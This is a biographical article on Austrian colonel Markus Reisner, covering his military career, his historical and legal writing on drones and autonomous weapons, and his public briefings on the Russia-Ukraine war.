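# Markus Reisner: Austrian officer, military historian and analyst of the war in Ukraine

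## Military training, deployments and posts

Markus Reisner (born 10 March 1978) is an Austrian army officer and military historian who became widely known for explaining Russia's war against Ukraine. From 2022 the Austrian Armed Forces published his video briefings on YouTube, first in German and later also in English, and newspapers and broadcasters in Austria, Germany and Switzerland interviewed him. *loyal*, the magazine of the German reservists' association, titled its profile of him "Der Kriegserklärer", a pun on *Kriegserklärung* (declaration of war) and *Erklärer* (someone who explains). Reisner is a colonel, and his main job since March 2024 has been heading the Institute for Officer Training at the Theresian Military Academy in Wiener Neustadt, south of Vienna, where Austria trains its officers.

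### The army of a neutral state

The Austrian Armed Forces (Bundesheer) combine career soldiers, conscripts and a militia of part-time reservists. A constitutional law of October 1955 commits Austria to permanent neutrality and bars it from joining military alliances or allowing foreign bases on its soil. Austria is therefore not a member of NATO, though it belongs to the European Union.

Austria's neutrality law rules out alliances but not missions abroad, and the country sends troops under UN, EU and even NATO-led commands. *Unser Heer 2025* (2026), an annual overview from the army's magazine *Truppendienst*, describes an EU battlegroup, on call all year, as the main effort of 2025, alongside support for the Austrian contingent with the UN force in Lebanon. An officer like Reisner could therefore gain considerable experience in foreign conflicts, although Austria had no allies and was not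 at war itself.

The Russian attack of February 2022 changed what Austria expects of its army. In the Bundesministerium für Landesverteidigung's *Stellungnahme und Begleitschreiben*, a statement to parliament, defence minister Klaudia Tanner wrote that hardly anyone had been able to imagine such a conventional war of aggression in Europe, and that Austria, as a neutral state, had to review and adapt its defence. In the *Jahrbuch 2025* (2025), the yearbook of the Theresianische Militärakademie, the military academy's commandant, Major General Karl Pronhagl, gives 2032 as the target date by which the Bundesheer should be able to defend Austria against any military attack.

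Reisner is also a General Staff officer, which is a qualification, not a rank. Such officers have passed a long course at the National Defence Academy (Landesverteidigungsakademie) in Vienna. The academy's *Jahresbericht 2021* (2022) describes it as the army's highest institution for research and teaching. The course opens the way to senior planning and command posts, and its graduates add "des Generalstabsdienstes" (of the General Staff service) to their rank. Rudolf Striedinger, who started on the same track as Reisner, rose to chief of the General Staff. He did national service as a one-year volunteer in 1979, entered the Theresian Military Academy in 1980, commanded an infantry company and began General Staff training in 1988, according to the *Curriculum Vitae* from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

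### From volunteer to special forces

Reisner joined the Bundesheer in 1997 as a one-year volunteer, a form of national service for conscripts who want to train as leaders. He then spent a preparatory semester in Allentsteig, Lower Austria, and attended the Theresian Military Academy in Wiener Neustadt from 1998 to 2002.

The Theresianische Militärakademie's *Jahrbuch 2023* (2023) records a ceremony in June 2023 for 25 years of degree-level officer training, which puts its start in 1998, the year Reisner entered the academy. His year group must have been among the first to graduate with an academic degree as well as the rank of lieutenant. The yearbooks print "Mag. (FH)", a degree from a university of applied sciences, before his name, and he probably earned it there.

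Reisner's first posting was Reconnaissance Battalion 2 in Salzburg. Until 2004 he served in an armoured reconnaissance company as platoon commander, deputy company commander and training officer. These details come from an article he wrote himself for *Truppendienst*, but there is no particular reason to doubt them, since they describe a normal first posting for a young officer.

In 2004 Reisner moved to the Jagdkommando, the Bundesheer's special forces unit, which is also based in Wiener Neustadt. He stayed until 2013, longer than he has spent in any other unit. During his last three years there, he was also writing a doctoral thesis in history at the University of Vienna.

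### Deployments abroad

*Colonel Dr. Markus Reisner, PhD*, a short biography from the Clausewitz Network for Strategic Studies, gives the fullest list of Reisner's deployments: Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Afghanistan, Iraq, Chad, "Central Africa" and Mali. European Forum Alpbach's speaker page, *Markus Reisner* (2023), lists the same countries but groups the first two as "the Balkans". The German American Conference's biography, *Colonel Markus Reisner*, mentions extensive experience in special operations and deployments in conflict zones but doesn't name the countries.

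The three biographies agree, but they are probably closer to one source than to three, because speakers usually supply their own biographies and Reisner has sat on the Clausewitz Network's board since 2023. They give neither years nor tasks for his deployments, so for Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo and Iraq, only the country is known.

More is public about Reisner's time in Afghanistan, Chad and Mali, mostly because he has talked about it. In a 2025 episode of SPARTANAT's *Fearless Patched Podcast*, he described his own time in the field rather than the war in Ukraine, his usual subject. SPARTANAT, an online magazine for military news and equipment, has published books on drones that he co-wrote, so the setting was friendly. The written summary of the episode comes with a warning about its accounts of explosions and what they do to soldiers. Its English version needs some care because it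 translates "Jagdkommando" as "hunting command" and calls the *loyal* portrait "The War Declarer".

In Afghanistan, Reisner commanded an international reconnaissance team, according to the podcast summary. He also served there with the Combined Joint Psychological Operations Task Force, and wrote about it in the *Truppendienst* article "Einsatz bei der Combined Joint Psychological Operations Task Force (CJPOTF) in Afghanistan". "Combined" means that several nations take part, and "joint" means that several services do. Psychological operations are planned attempts to influence what a population or an opponent thinks and does, for example through radio, print or conversation.

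The task force belonged to ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, and worked from Kabul. In Defence IQ's interview *The PsyOps Bell Curve*, James McLeod-Hatch, the task force's outgoing chief of target audience analysis, discussed changes to the "Counter Propaganda Master Narrative", the blueprint for all psychological operations in the country. McLeod-Hatch had also drawn up a list of twelve lessons. So the work involved studying audiences as well as sending them messages. It is unclear whether Reisner led the reconnaissance team during the same tour or on a separate one.

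Austrian work of this kind in Afghanistan is well documented. *TD e-paper 1/2022* (Schiller, 2022), a collection of articles by the officer in charge of the Bundesheer's psychological operations department, has a chapter on its deployments in Chad and Afghanistan. The information about Reisner's own work there comes from Reisner himself.

The podcast spends the most time on a Jagdkommando mission in the area where Chad, Sudan and the Central African Republic meet. The Austrians worked with special forces from other countries, and one of their tasks was to protect local people from attacks by armed militias. The English summary describes Reisner as "the commanding officer of the Austrian hunting command" in the area. This probably means that he led the Jagdkommando soldiers deployed there, not the whole unit, which is based in Wiener Neustadt.

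The description fits EUFOR Tchad/RCA, the EU force that operated in eastern Chad and the north-east of the Central African Republic in 2008 and 2009, when the war in Sudan's Darfur region was spreading across the border. Those dates fall in the middle of Reisner's Jagdkommando years. If this is the right mission, "Chad" and "Central Africa" in the biographies may refer to a single deployment, and there may have been fewer than seven tours behind the seven names on the list.

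It also appears to have been his most demanding deployment as a commander, judging by the podcast summary, which mentions complex leadership responsibilities under time pressure. No outside account of his part in it has come to light, which is not very surprising because special forces rarely publish who did what.

In Mali, Reisner was the staff officer responsible for security. In a mission of this sort, that means working out how an attack might come and making sure that camps, convoys and people can survive it. Such an officer has to plan for explosive devices and attacks on military installations, the threats that SPARTANAT lists for the episode as a whole. The page also has a photograph of him in Mali.

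The mission is unnamed in the summary but was most likely the EU's training mission for the Malian army, where Austria kept a contingent. The Parlamentarische Bundesheerkommission, the parliamentary body that hears soldiers' complaints, reported on an inspection visit to the contingent. The EU mission began in 2013, the year Reisner left the Jagdkommando, so he almost certainly served in Mali later in his career, after moving from leading small teams to staff work.

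The evidence for Reisner's deployments is uneven but not suspicious. Austria sent soldiers to these places, he was in the kind of unit that went, and his accounts are specific about his roles. No outsider has described how well he did the jobs.

### General Staff course, ministries and the Development Department

From 2014 to 2016 Reisner took the 20th General Staff Course at the National Defence Academy. He was in his late thirties and had been an officer for twelve years when it began, compared with five for Striedinger. He most likely started later because of his time in special forces and his doctorate.

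He spent 2017 and 2018 away from the troops, working as an adviser to the foreign ministry. The subject of that advice is not on record. In 2018 he also advised the defence ministry, and he has belonged to its advisory board on military history since 2017. In 2017 he finished a second doctorate, this time at the law faculty in Vienna.

In June 2020 he became head of the Development Department of the Theresian Military Academy, which English biographies call the "Research Department" or "Research and Development". In the academy's 2023 yearbook, Pronhagl describes the department as the Bundesheer's centre of expertise for distance learning and simulation. Simulation here means software in which officers command virtual units. For the exercise Steinfeld23 in July 2023, the academy linked its command simulation with about 1,700 real soldiers moving around southern Lower Austria. The department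 also manages research and coordinates the academy's projects with those of the National Defence Academy and the ministry.

Reisner held this post when Russia attacked Ukraine in February 2022, and during that time he recorded the briefings that made him well known. His job description did not call for regular commentary on a war.

### Commander of the Guard

On 1 September 2022, half a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine, Reisner took command of the Guard (*Gardebataillon*) in Vienna. The battalion provides the guard of honour at state visits and national holidays, which is how most Austrians know it. Wikipedia's *Gardebataillon* describes it as a light infantry force with ceremonial duties, stationed only at the Maria Theresien Barracks in Vienna. Its soldiers also train to protect sites and people in the capital.

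Commanding a battalion is a natural step for an officer who has completed the General Staff course. After years of advisory and development work, Reisner commanded the Guard, a battalion with hundreds of soldiers, for eighteen months until 29 February 2024. He continued to analyse the war in Ukraine publicly during that time, and the programme at Alpbach in August 2023 listed him as commander of the Guard.

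It is unclear whether Reisner held two posts at once in this period. The German American Conference introduced him as both commander of the Guard and head of research and development at the academy, which may be correct or a careless error. The Theresianische Militärakademie's *Jahrbuch 2024* (2024) records that on 1 March 2024 the academy welcomed Reisner as the new head of the Institute for Officer Training and Colonel Manfred Stacher as the new head of the Development Department. If Stacher directly succeeded Reisner, then Reisner formally remained head of the department while he commanded the Guard, and someone else presumably ran it from day to day.

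After that date there is no such doubt, and the old title is outdated, but it has persisted. The CNSS biography lists him as head of both the institute and the research department, and the academy's own web page on the war still listed him as head of the Development Department in November 2025.

### Training the next officers

Reisner took over the Institute for Officer Training on 1 March 2024 from Colonel Georg Kunovjanek, who had run it for almost a year after its long-term head, Brigadier Jürgen Wörgötter, left at the end of May 2023. Reisner also became director of the bachelor's degree in military leadership, which most future career officers take. Kunovjanek went back to running the institute's other degree, which trains officers for communications, electronic warfare and cyber defence. In the 2025 yearbook Reisner signs as a colonel of the General Staff service.

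The three-year training alternates academic semesters with courses in a particular branch, such as infantry or artillery, and leads up to a large field exercise in the summer and bachelor's examinations in September. On 2 October 2025 there were 271 cadets across the three year groups, including seven women. A few cadets came from Bosnia and Herzegovina and from Montenegro, whose armies send cadets to Wiener Neustadt under an Austrian programme for the western Balkans.

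In Reisner's first months, most of the institute took part in Schutzschild 24, the Bundesheer's largest exercise in ten years. Waldviertel 25 followed in June 2025, with the 4th Panzergrenadier Brigade (mechanised infantry) and units from all over the country. It focused on the defence of Austria itself, which had become the top priority again after 2022.

The biggest change under Reisner is a new syllabus, Curriculum 2024, which the military leadership degree has been phasing in since the winter semester of 2024/25. Both he and Kunovjanek call the adjustment long overdue. Reisner writes in the 2025 yearbook that he is especially proud that the syllabus reflects current developments in warfare. He means above all the tens of thousands of drones in the air at once, the constant electronic warfare and the growing role of artificial intelligence seen in Ukraine. He also insists that old principles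 such as tactical flexibility and quick reaction now need more emphasis.

Reisner put Curriculum 2024 into practice, but the academy was already preparing it in 2023, while he was commanding the Guard, so it is unclear how much of it is his own work. Kunovjanek stresses that it takes up feedback from the army's units more fully than any earlier curriculum. The institute's annual conference reflects Reisner's interests more clearly. In May 2025 it brought together 20 speakers from 14 countries to discuss autonomous warfare, the use of weapons and vehicles that act partly without human control, which he had written about for years.

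The post also involves ceremonial duties. On 27 September 2024, Reisner gave the opening address when the academy commissioned 74 new officers, 72 of them for the Bundesheer. According to the Theresianische Militärakademie's *Militärisch-akademische Feier* (2024), he told them to wear the lieutenant's star with pride, set an example and make courageous decisions. He also asked their future superiors to accept them as comrades. A year later he reported 122 new officers, including part-time militia officers, and an incoming class of 105.

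Reisner needs those numbers to keep rising. He writes that finances hampered the army's officer training for years, but that the main worry now is finding people. In the 2024 yearbook, Kunovjanek had written more bluntly that applications were still falling and did not meet the need. The army wants to be able to defend the country by 2032, so it has to find its lieutenants now. Reisner argues that everyone in uniform must help with recruiting and that the profession has to look interesting to the public. Reisner, the best known of the Bundesheer's media experts, adds that these experts make an important contribution to this and that the academy is especially well represented among them.

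## Doctorates and books

Reisner published his first book, about the bombing of Wiener Neustadt, in 2006, before he had a degree in history. He was in his late twenties and serving in the Jagdkommando. He later took two doctorates at the University of Vienna, one in history and one at the law faculty. Most of what he published before 2022 is about the Second World War or drones.

### The air war over Austria

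Wiener Neustadt was an obvious subject for him, since he had gone to school there, trained there as an officer and was stationed there. The strategic bombing of Austria also began there, on 13 August 1943, when American bombers from North Africa attacked the city's Messerschmitt aircraft plant.

According to Etschmann and Bauer's *Aerial Warfare, Air Defence and Flak Towers in the Austrian Area*, the Luftwaffe had no more than 160 operational single-engined fighters on Austrian airfields between that August and June 1944. It moved 43 more anti-aircraft batteries into the region after the raid. By June 1944 a division with 432 guns stood in and around Vienna, still too few to stop the bombers. Austria-Forum's *Bombenkrieg* lists more than 80,000 tons of bombs dropped on Austria, about 30,000 dead and 12,000 destroyed buildings and other structures. The heaviest raids came in February and March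 1945.

Reisner's *Bomben auf Wiener Neustadt* (Bombs on Wiener Neustadt) covers the raids on the city from 1943 to 1945. The subtitle describes the city as one of the most important armaments centres of the German Reich, which is presumably why he gave it a whole book. Earlier histories were brief. Ulrich (1978), in *Der Luftkrieg über Österreich 1939*, covered the air war over all of Austria in 67 pages, and Rauchensteiner (1983), in *Der Luftangriff auf Wiener Neustadt am 13. August 1943*, spent 46 pages on the first raid alone.

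Kral, a publisher in Lower Austria, issued the book's third edition in 2014. Reaching three editions is a good result for local military history and shows that the book found readers, but it doesn't show that historians approved of it. No review by a historian has been found for this or any of his other books on the war.

From 2010 Reisner widened the subject to all of Austria. His history thesis, supervised by the Viennese historian Lothar Höbelt, covered the air war over the country from 1943 to 1945. Reisner's CV dates the degree to 2014, but other biographies give 2013 as the year he finished, perhaps because he submitted the thesis then. So the first edition of the Wiener Neustadt book came before his doctoral training. The third could draw on research that a university had examined, though it is unclear how much he revised.

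### A Wehrmacht officer's memories and the battle for Vienna

*Unter Rommels Kommando* (Under Rommel's Command) follows Hans Höller, a Wehrmacht officer, from North Africa to Normandy. The title of the first edition, from 2012, includes Höller's name. The 2017 edition lists him as Reisner's co-author and credits contributions by Andreas Hartinger. Höller's memoirs came out in English in 2022 as *D-Day Tank Hunter*.

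A biographer can weigh such an officer's account against other evidence, but in a memoir the officer decides what to tell. His testimony is valuable on what fighting was like from where he stood. It is much weaker on whatever he had reason to leave out, which for a Wehrmacht officer may include crimes he saw and what he thought of the regime. An editor can address this by checking the account against unit war diaries and adding notes, but it is unclear how far Reisner did so. The titles advertise combat and Rommel's name, and none suggests a critical edition, though publishers often have a say in titles.

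Reisner worked with Kral again on *Die Schlacht um Wien 1945* (The Battle for Vienna 1945), published in 2020. The Red Army reached Vienna in early April 1945 and had taken it by 13 April, after days of street fighting. The battle came only weeks after the heaviest air raids, so the book begins roughly where an account of the air war would end.

In Vienna itself, the effects of the bombing and the battle are hard to separate. The Vienna War Damage Plan records on 48 map sheets what air raids and ground fighting destroyed between March 1944 and April 1945 (Pantillon, 2024, *Der Wiener Kriegsschädenplan*). Pantillon compared the plan with a separate survey and found significant differences in how the two recorded and assessed damage to buildings. The record of physical damage is therefore unsettled, and Reisner is well placed to examine it because he has worked on both the bombing and the battle.

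### *Robotic Wars*

In 2013 Reisner enrolled in the law faculty's PhD programme, Interdisciplinary Legal Studies. His supervisor was Christian Stadler, who has written on just war and military ethics. His thesis, *Robotic Wars* (Reisner, 2017), is about what makes the military use of unmanned systems legitimate and where its limits lie.

He explains in the introduction how he came to the subject. In Bosnia, as the commander responsible, he had requested a tactical drone for the first time, to reconnoitre a target. In Afghanistan he had watched a war in which one side used partly autonomous armed systems. During a sabbatical in 2009 and 2010 he advised EMT, a German company that makes small tactical drones, and had long conversations with its engineers about the two-faced character of what they were building. Reisner mentions this work on the first page but names the company only in the CV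 at the end. (The same CV confirms that he served in Chad and Central Africa with EUFOR Tchad/RCA.)

The consultancy is relevant because he also recommends that the Bundesheer consider the advantages of unmanned systems when it buys equipment. But the thesis is hardly promotional. He asks whether increasingly autonomous weapons comply with existing international law and present-day ethics, or whether states need new law and exact ethical limits. The first part, "Drone Killing", covers the systems and how armed forces use them. "Legal Killing" covers international law, and "Just Killing" covers ethics, drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger, Günther Anders and Herbert Marcuse.

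Reisner based the thesis on a close reading of treaties, American and British military papers, UN reports, and secret files published by The Intercept and WikiLeaks, so it contains little new data. Its strength is that Reisner, as an officer, combines knowledge of how armed forces choose and attack targets with legal analysis. He also conveys well how widespread drones had become, noting that the Pentagon counted 10,964 in its inventory and that Iraqi troops advancing on Mosul in the winter of 2016/17 found workshops where Islamic State had turned shop-bought quadcopters into weapons.

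His main warning example is less well supported. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system connects radar, missiles and a database of signatures, and it works so fast that the human operator mostly supervises. The US Navy's investigators concluded that Aegis had worked properly and had shown the aircraft climbing, and that the crew, under stress, had misread the data. Reisner instead writes that the system mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and the captain acted on that, and he wrongly attributes this finding to the official investigation. The case still gives reason to worry about people working with fast machines, but the concern is that they may misread correct information when they have only minutes to interpret it.

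Reisner distinguishes three degrees of human control, using the usual English terms. With a human "in the loop", a person must release the weapon. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can act by itself while a person watches and can step in. A system "out of the loop" acts without human release or supervision. He writes that weapons of the time could already find and track a target and fire a guided missile, but a human still triggered the attack.

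He ends with four recommendations. The public should prepare for far more unmanned weapons, and Austria, which nobody suspects of warlike aims, is well placed to research them. Such weapons are compatible with international law as long as states don't use them to weaken or evade it, and the UN should set up a permanent, independent body of experts on fully autonomous systems. The decision over life and death must remain with humans. The Bundesheer should be open to unmanned systems, which protect its own soldiers and can make attacks more lawful, because a drone pilot can watch a target for hours without fearing for his life.

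The second and third recommendations don't fit together as neatly as he suggests. To keep weapons within the law, he asks for a human who monitors the system and can stop a mistake at once, which is control "on the loop". To keep them ethical, he wants a human to make the decision to kill, which is control "in the loop". Yet he expects the operator's role to become purely supervisory in the medium term. A supervisor with a few seconds to object, as in the situation he describes aboard the *Vincennes*, is not really making the decision.

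He gives two reasons for reserving the decision to humans. The first is that machines will never reach human reason, because reason requires intuition and an understanding of oneself as human. He asserts this more than he argues for it, and it was a risky claim about computers even in 2017. The second is that whoever kills must look at the opponent, judge his guilt and examine whether killing him is legitimate, and nobody can hand that responsibility to a machine. This argument is much stronger because it holds however clever machines become, and he did not need the first one to make it.

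Reisner thought the states doing most to develop such weapons were unlikely to accept regulation soon, but he hoped public debate might eventually lead to a treaty restricting or banning fully autonomous weapons. He also wrote that conventional wars between states seemed to be becoming the exception, a view many people held in 2017.

In 2018 the Berlin publisher Miles released *Robotic Wars* as a book, with the same title and subtitle as the thesis. In it, Reisner asks a wider audience the central question of whether people want machines with artificial intelligence to make decisions about life and death.

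### The legality of drone strikes

In the same year, Reisner (2018) published *Current drone warfare in the light of the prohibition of interventions*, an article on one legal question from the thesis, whether a state may send a drone into another country to kill someone there. Its abstract repeats several sentences from the thesis abstract, so the two are best read as one piece of work.

The argument starts with Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which forbids states from using or threatening force against another state's territory or political independence. Reisner reads it broadly, to cover any military force inside another country. Some authors exempt brief "surgical" strikes, as Israel did after it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. He mentions this view in a footnote but does not adopt it. A drone strike in another country therefore breaks the Charter unless an exception applies, and it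 also infringes that country's sovereignty.

There are three possible justifications. A state may defend itself under Article 51 if an armed attack occurs, the Security Council may authorise force, or the government of the country concerned may ask for help. The type of aircraft makes no difference, because a drone is legally the same as a manned bomber in this respect.

He then examines whether the strikes were legal in each country. He considers those in Afghanistan lawful because after 11 September 2001 the United States could invoke self-defence, backed by two Security Council resolutions, and from 2002 it could also cite the new Afghan government's request for support. Iraq's elected government also asked for help. Pakistan is a harder case because its government condemned the strikes in public but probably tolerated them in private, since the CIA and the US Air Force appear to have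 flown drones from an airfield in Baluchistan until 2011. Pakistan closed that base to the Americans after US aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers. Reisner concludes that if no agreement remained after that, any further strike broke international law.

To support this he cites *Congo v. Uganda*, in which the International Court of Justice held that Congo's inability to stop attacks from its territory gave Uganda no right to send in troops. He admits that experts dispute the ruling. The ruling matters because the US rules for strikes outside war zones, published in 2016, require an assessment that the local government "cannot or will not" deal with the threat. If the court was right, a government's weakness does not amount to consent.

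In Yemen the government seems to have asked for American help at times, but probably not for every mission. In Somalia it was doubtful whether there was any recognised authority that could ask. France and others claimed self-defence against Islamic State in Syria. Reisner leaves open whether the Paris terror attacks were grave enough to count as an armed attack, and whether Article 51 applies to a group that is not a state.

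He concludes that the United States, Britain and France were acting without a clear mandate in Pakistan, Yemen, Syria and Somalia. Russia, he writes, could point to an invitation from the Syrian government but was clearly violating international law in Ukraine. He wrote this four years before the full-scale invasion. The article's subtitle lists ten countries, but the article properly examines the legal case for only six of them. It mentions Israel, Libya, Mali and the Philippines at most in passing.

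Even with a lawful reason to use force, attackers must follow international humanitarian law, the law on how parties fight. It requires them to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and not cause unnecessary suffering. Reisner applies these rules to "signature strikes", in which the United States chose people by their pattern of behaviour rather than from a list of known targets. It pieced these patterns together from intercepted calls, informants and aerial surveillance. Reisner writes that this practice puts killing the target ahead of protecting civilians and "clearly violates" humanitarian law.

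That verdict is premature. He says in his first footnote that the article does not examine violations of humanitarian law, and he analyses no actual signature strike. Firing a mortar identifies someone as a fighter, but travelling in a convoy of armed men may not. The legality depends on which patterns of behaviour the Americans accepted, and he doesn't discuss them.

Reisner's analysis almost entirely omits human rights law. Heyns, Akande and colleagues argue in *The International Law Framework Regulating the Use of Armed Drones* that a strike must satisfy all three of the law on the use of force, humanitarian law and human rights law. Human rights law is strictest outside armed conflict, where the state may kill only as a last resort to protect life. Some of the strikes in Reisner's grey area may well have taken place outside armed conflict, so including human rights law would probably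 have strengthened his case against them.

In the article, Reisner also assesses the military value of targeted killings by drone, citing 48 known cases under George W. Bush and 307 under Barack Obama between 2009 and 2013. He accepts that they worked tactically, and quotes a captured Taliban commander who said that nothing frightened his side more than drones and bombing from the air. But he thinks that civilian deaths bring insurgents new recruits, and that killing their leaders is often a Pyrrhic victory. This is plausible, though he gives no figures on recruitment. He is more careful with American figures, pointing out that the documents on one Afghan operation don't show whether the 219 people the US military counted as enemies killed really were combatants.

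### From law to handbooks

Reisner also warned that it was only a matter of time before insurgents and terrorists had powerful unmanned systems. By his own evidence, this was already happening: Hezbollah had flown an Iranian drone over Israel in 2012, and Islamic State was using drones in Iraq and Syria. He wrote about state and non-state users of drones in a 2018 anthology from the Institut für Friedenssicherung und Konfliktmanagement, a peace and conflict research institute. In 2019 he published an eight-page article, "Drones … the poor man's Airforce", in *Truppendienst*.

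Reisner then published two handbooks with SPARTANAT. He wrote *Die taktische Drohne* (The Tactical Drone, 2022) with Christian Väth, and *Defense against Drones*, which appeared in English translation in 2024, with Väth and Kristóf Nagy. Judging by the titles, his interest had moved from whether armed forces may use drones to how soldiers use and survive them. CNSS still lists the use and future of unmanned reconnaissance and weapon systems as his main field of research.

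### Teaching and advising

Reisner has taught at the University of Applied Sciences Wiener Neustadt since 2011, when he had neither doctorate. According to the CV in his thesis, he also became a senior instructor and researcher at the National Defence Academy's institute for higher military command in 2016, after the General Staff course. He still held that post when he completed his PhD.

Reisner sits on the military history advisory board of the defence ministry's Scientific Commission. One of the board's projects appears to be a list of Austrian university theses on military history, and the national archive, the Österreichisches Staatsarchiv, makes it available. The list includes dissertations and shorter degree theses on subjects from the South Tyrol offensive of 1916 to the Austrian railways in the First World War.

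## How the Ukraine analyses are made and reach the public

Reisner began commenting on the war in writing. Worried citizens were sending in many questions when Russia attacked, and the Bundesheer answered the most common ones in a series called "3 questions – 3 answers". Reisner, then head of the Development Department, wrote the second instalment, which SPARTANAT's *UKRAINE* (2022) published on 24 February, the first day of the invasion. The editors noted that "this time" Colonel Reisner was answering, so the army probably planned to share the work among several experts.

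He had a few sentences for each answer. He took Russia's aims from Vladimir Putin's announcement three days earlier, which called for a demilitarised, neutral Ukraine outside NATO. This was weak evidence, since a government about to start a war has reasons to misstate its aims, but little else was available that day. He saw no sign that the war would spread, because that would require a Russian attack on a NATO country, but he thought a second Cold War was possible. He based his answer about annexation on the UN Charter, which he had also used in his article on drone strikes.

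By 16 April the series had reached part 23, at about three instalments a week, and the questions had become more military. In part 15, published in SPARTANAT, he answered questions on anti-tank weapons, attacks on senior Russian commanders, and combined-arms fighting, in which tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft support one another. Part 23, also in SPARTANAT, covered the siege of Mariupol and the offensive he expected next.

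The defence magazine Militär Aktuell printed what look like the same answers. Reisner wrote that the battle for Mariupol was in its final phase and gave reasons that readers could check: Ukrainian troops had repeatedly tried to break out to the north, and several videos showed large groups of them in captivity. SPARTANAT published another set of written answers for the first anniversary of the invasion, but by then his own videos had long been more prominent than his written answers.

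### The videos and their audience

The Theresian Military Academy's web page on the war, *Russisch-Ukrainischer Krieg*, presents the videos as short analyses for the public. It lists briefings from June 2023, May 2024, October 2024 and February 2025, far enough apart for each to cover a whole stage of the war. Two of the descriptions give the day of the war that Reisner was analysing, and both videos were published less than a week later, so the army releases the videos fairly quickly.

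Both 2024 descriptions cover what Russian forces were doing and leave out the Ukrainians. That emphasis makes sense because Russia was doing most of the attacking, and it also suits an analyst who wants to explain a threat to his own country.

At first most viewers lived in German-speaking countries. In June 2022 the Bundesheer released a briefing in English, "Heavy Weapons to Ukraine: Heavy Metal & Rock 'n' Roll". Others followed in September on influencing how people think, a subject Reisner knew from Afghanistan, and in January 2023 on the lessons of the first year. Around the invasion's first anniversary he was a guest on the Indian podcast Bharatvaarta, and he has spoken in a webinar series at the University of Leeds.

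The best audience figures come from *Ukraine's defense forces*, an article that Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform, published in February 2025 for the third anniversary of the full-scale invasion. The Bundesheer's channel had grown from 30,000 subscribers in 2022 to 262,000, and Reisner's videos drew hundreds of thousands of views. Those subscribers follow the army's whole channel, but his videos are probably why it grew almost ninefold.

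### Inside a briefing

Reisner sorts the war by time and by level. He divides it over time into numbered phases that follow the big offensives. In "Ein Abnützungskrieg" (A War of Attrition), the video of 18 October 2024, Russia's second summer offensive is the seventh phase. By April 2026 he was expecting another summer offensive and calling it phase ten. If he had counted each summer and winter as one phase, it would have been phase eleven, so the numbers seem to reflect his judgement of when the war changed rather than the calendar. The numbering is probably also why he told a newspaper in May 2026 that the war was in "round 10 of a boxing match", a remark repeated in the Bundesheer's *ÖBH-News 22. Mai 2026* (2026).

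He uses three levels, which are standard in officer training:

- The strategic level is about what a state wants from the war, and the people, industry, money and allies it can put into it.
- The operational level is about campaigns, in which commanders combine many battles over weeks or months to reach a larger goal.
- The tactical level is about single fights, and how small units move, shoot and survive.

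Distinguishing the levels is useful because success at one may not bring success at the next. Soldiers can take a village without opening the road to the city behind it, and a state can keep fighting after it loses the city.

"Das ukrainische Fegefeuer" (The Ukrainian Purgatory), from 21 February 2025, moves up through these levels. Reisner covered the different parts of the front, then both sides' use of drones, and finally the Munich Security Conference, which had just taken place, and Donald Trump's latest statements. He had already used the image of purgatory in December 2023, when he told the German news site tagesschau.de that "this miserable purgatory" was bringing more deaths but no result, and again in the *Augsburger Allgemeine* in September 2024.

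Reisner's reasoning is easiest to follow in a spring 2026 briefing, because Havelock (2026) summarized it in *Austrian Colonel Analyzes Russia-Ukraine Drone-Driven Stalemate as Summer Offensive Looms*. Havelock, a former US Navy SEAL, runs a media company for people in special operations.

Reisner's main tactical point was that drones had created a "kill zone" on both sides of the front line. Tanks, light vehicles and even motorcycles could hardly be used there, so both armies attacked in groups of two or three soldiers. Such small groups could take a position but couldn't push on in strength before the defenders recovered. Neither army could therefore turn local gains into a breakthrough anywhere along a front of some 1,300 kilometres.

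Each side was looking for a way out. Russia had drone units at battalion, brigade and division level, and used specialised formations such as Rubicon to isolate parts of the battlefield. Ukraine was increasing drone production faster than Russia, and machines were taking over some of the infantry's work because its army was short of men aged 20 to 35.

At the strategic level, Reisner worried most about air defence. Ukraine had received about 600 Patriot missiles in nearly 1,500 days, while defenders in the new Middle East conflict had fired 800 interceptors in three days. These figures may not be directly comparable, because "interceptors" may include other types of missile. But his conclusion that Ukraine now had to compete for scarce missiles doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

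From this he concluded that the war was at a stalemate and that Russia would attack again in summer, mainly in the Donbas, with supporting efforts towards Kharkiv, Sumy and Zaporizhzhia. The tactical evidence supports the conclusion about the stalemate well. The forecast is less well supported, at least in Havelock's summary, and seems to be based on where Russia had attacked before.

### What an outsider can know

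Both armies hide their losses, reserves and plans, but an analyst in Wiener Neustadt can still learn a lot from satellite images, official statements and the large amount of film from the front. These sources are good for establishing which weapons are in use, roughly where the front runs and whether a refinery has burned. They are much less useful for counting the dead or working out what commanders intend to do next month. The footage is also selective, because armies publish their successes. For example, the videos of prisoners from Mariupol were good evidence that Ukrainians had surrendered there, but they revealed little about Russian losses in the siege.

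In the 2026 briefing, Reisner put equipment losses at 1:2 in Ukraine's favour overall and 1:2.4 for armoured combat vehicles. Figures like these usually come from volunteers who count wrecks in photographs, so they miss any wreck that nobody photographs. Even a correct ratio doesn't show who is winning without figures for stocks and production, which are among the things governments hide. If Ukraine had 1,000 armoured vehicles and Russia 3,000, losses at 1:2 would leave Russia with 1,000 when Ukraine had none.

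In *Gedanken zu medientauglichen Militär-Experten*, an essay in a Swiss army journal, Rösli (2023) describes television experts who ignored this problem. One used the rate of Russian tank losses to argue that Russia would be unable to conduct operations from October 2023. Another looked for gaps in the Russian defences on satellite images. Rösli thought this showed only that the expert didn't understand how armies defend in depth. Commentators also assumed a range of 250 kilometres when they judged the effect of the British Storm Shadow missile, but that is the range of the export version. The missiles Ukraine received could probably fly more than 500 kilometres, and outsiders didn't know how many there were.

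Rösli, a retired General Staff colonel and historian, doesn't aim this criticism at Reisner, whom he names as one of the officers whose expertise shows in every public appearance. Still, Reisner doesn't always meet Rösli's standards. Rösli thinks that competent experts generally avoid forecasts and that historical analogies to this war show little more than that the speaker is well read. Reisner forecasts offensives, and in his text for Ukrinform he compared Ukraine's successes with Finland's against the Soviet Union.

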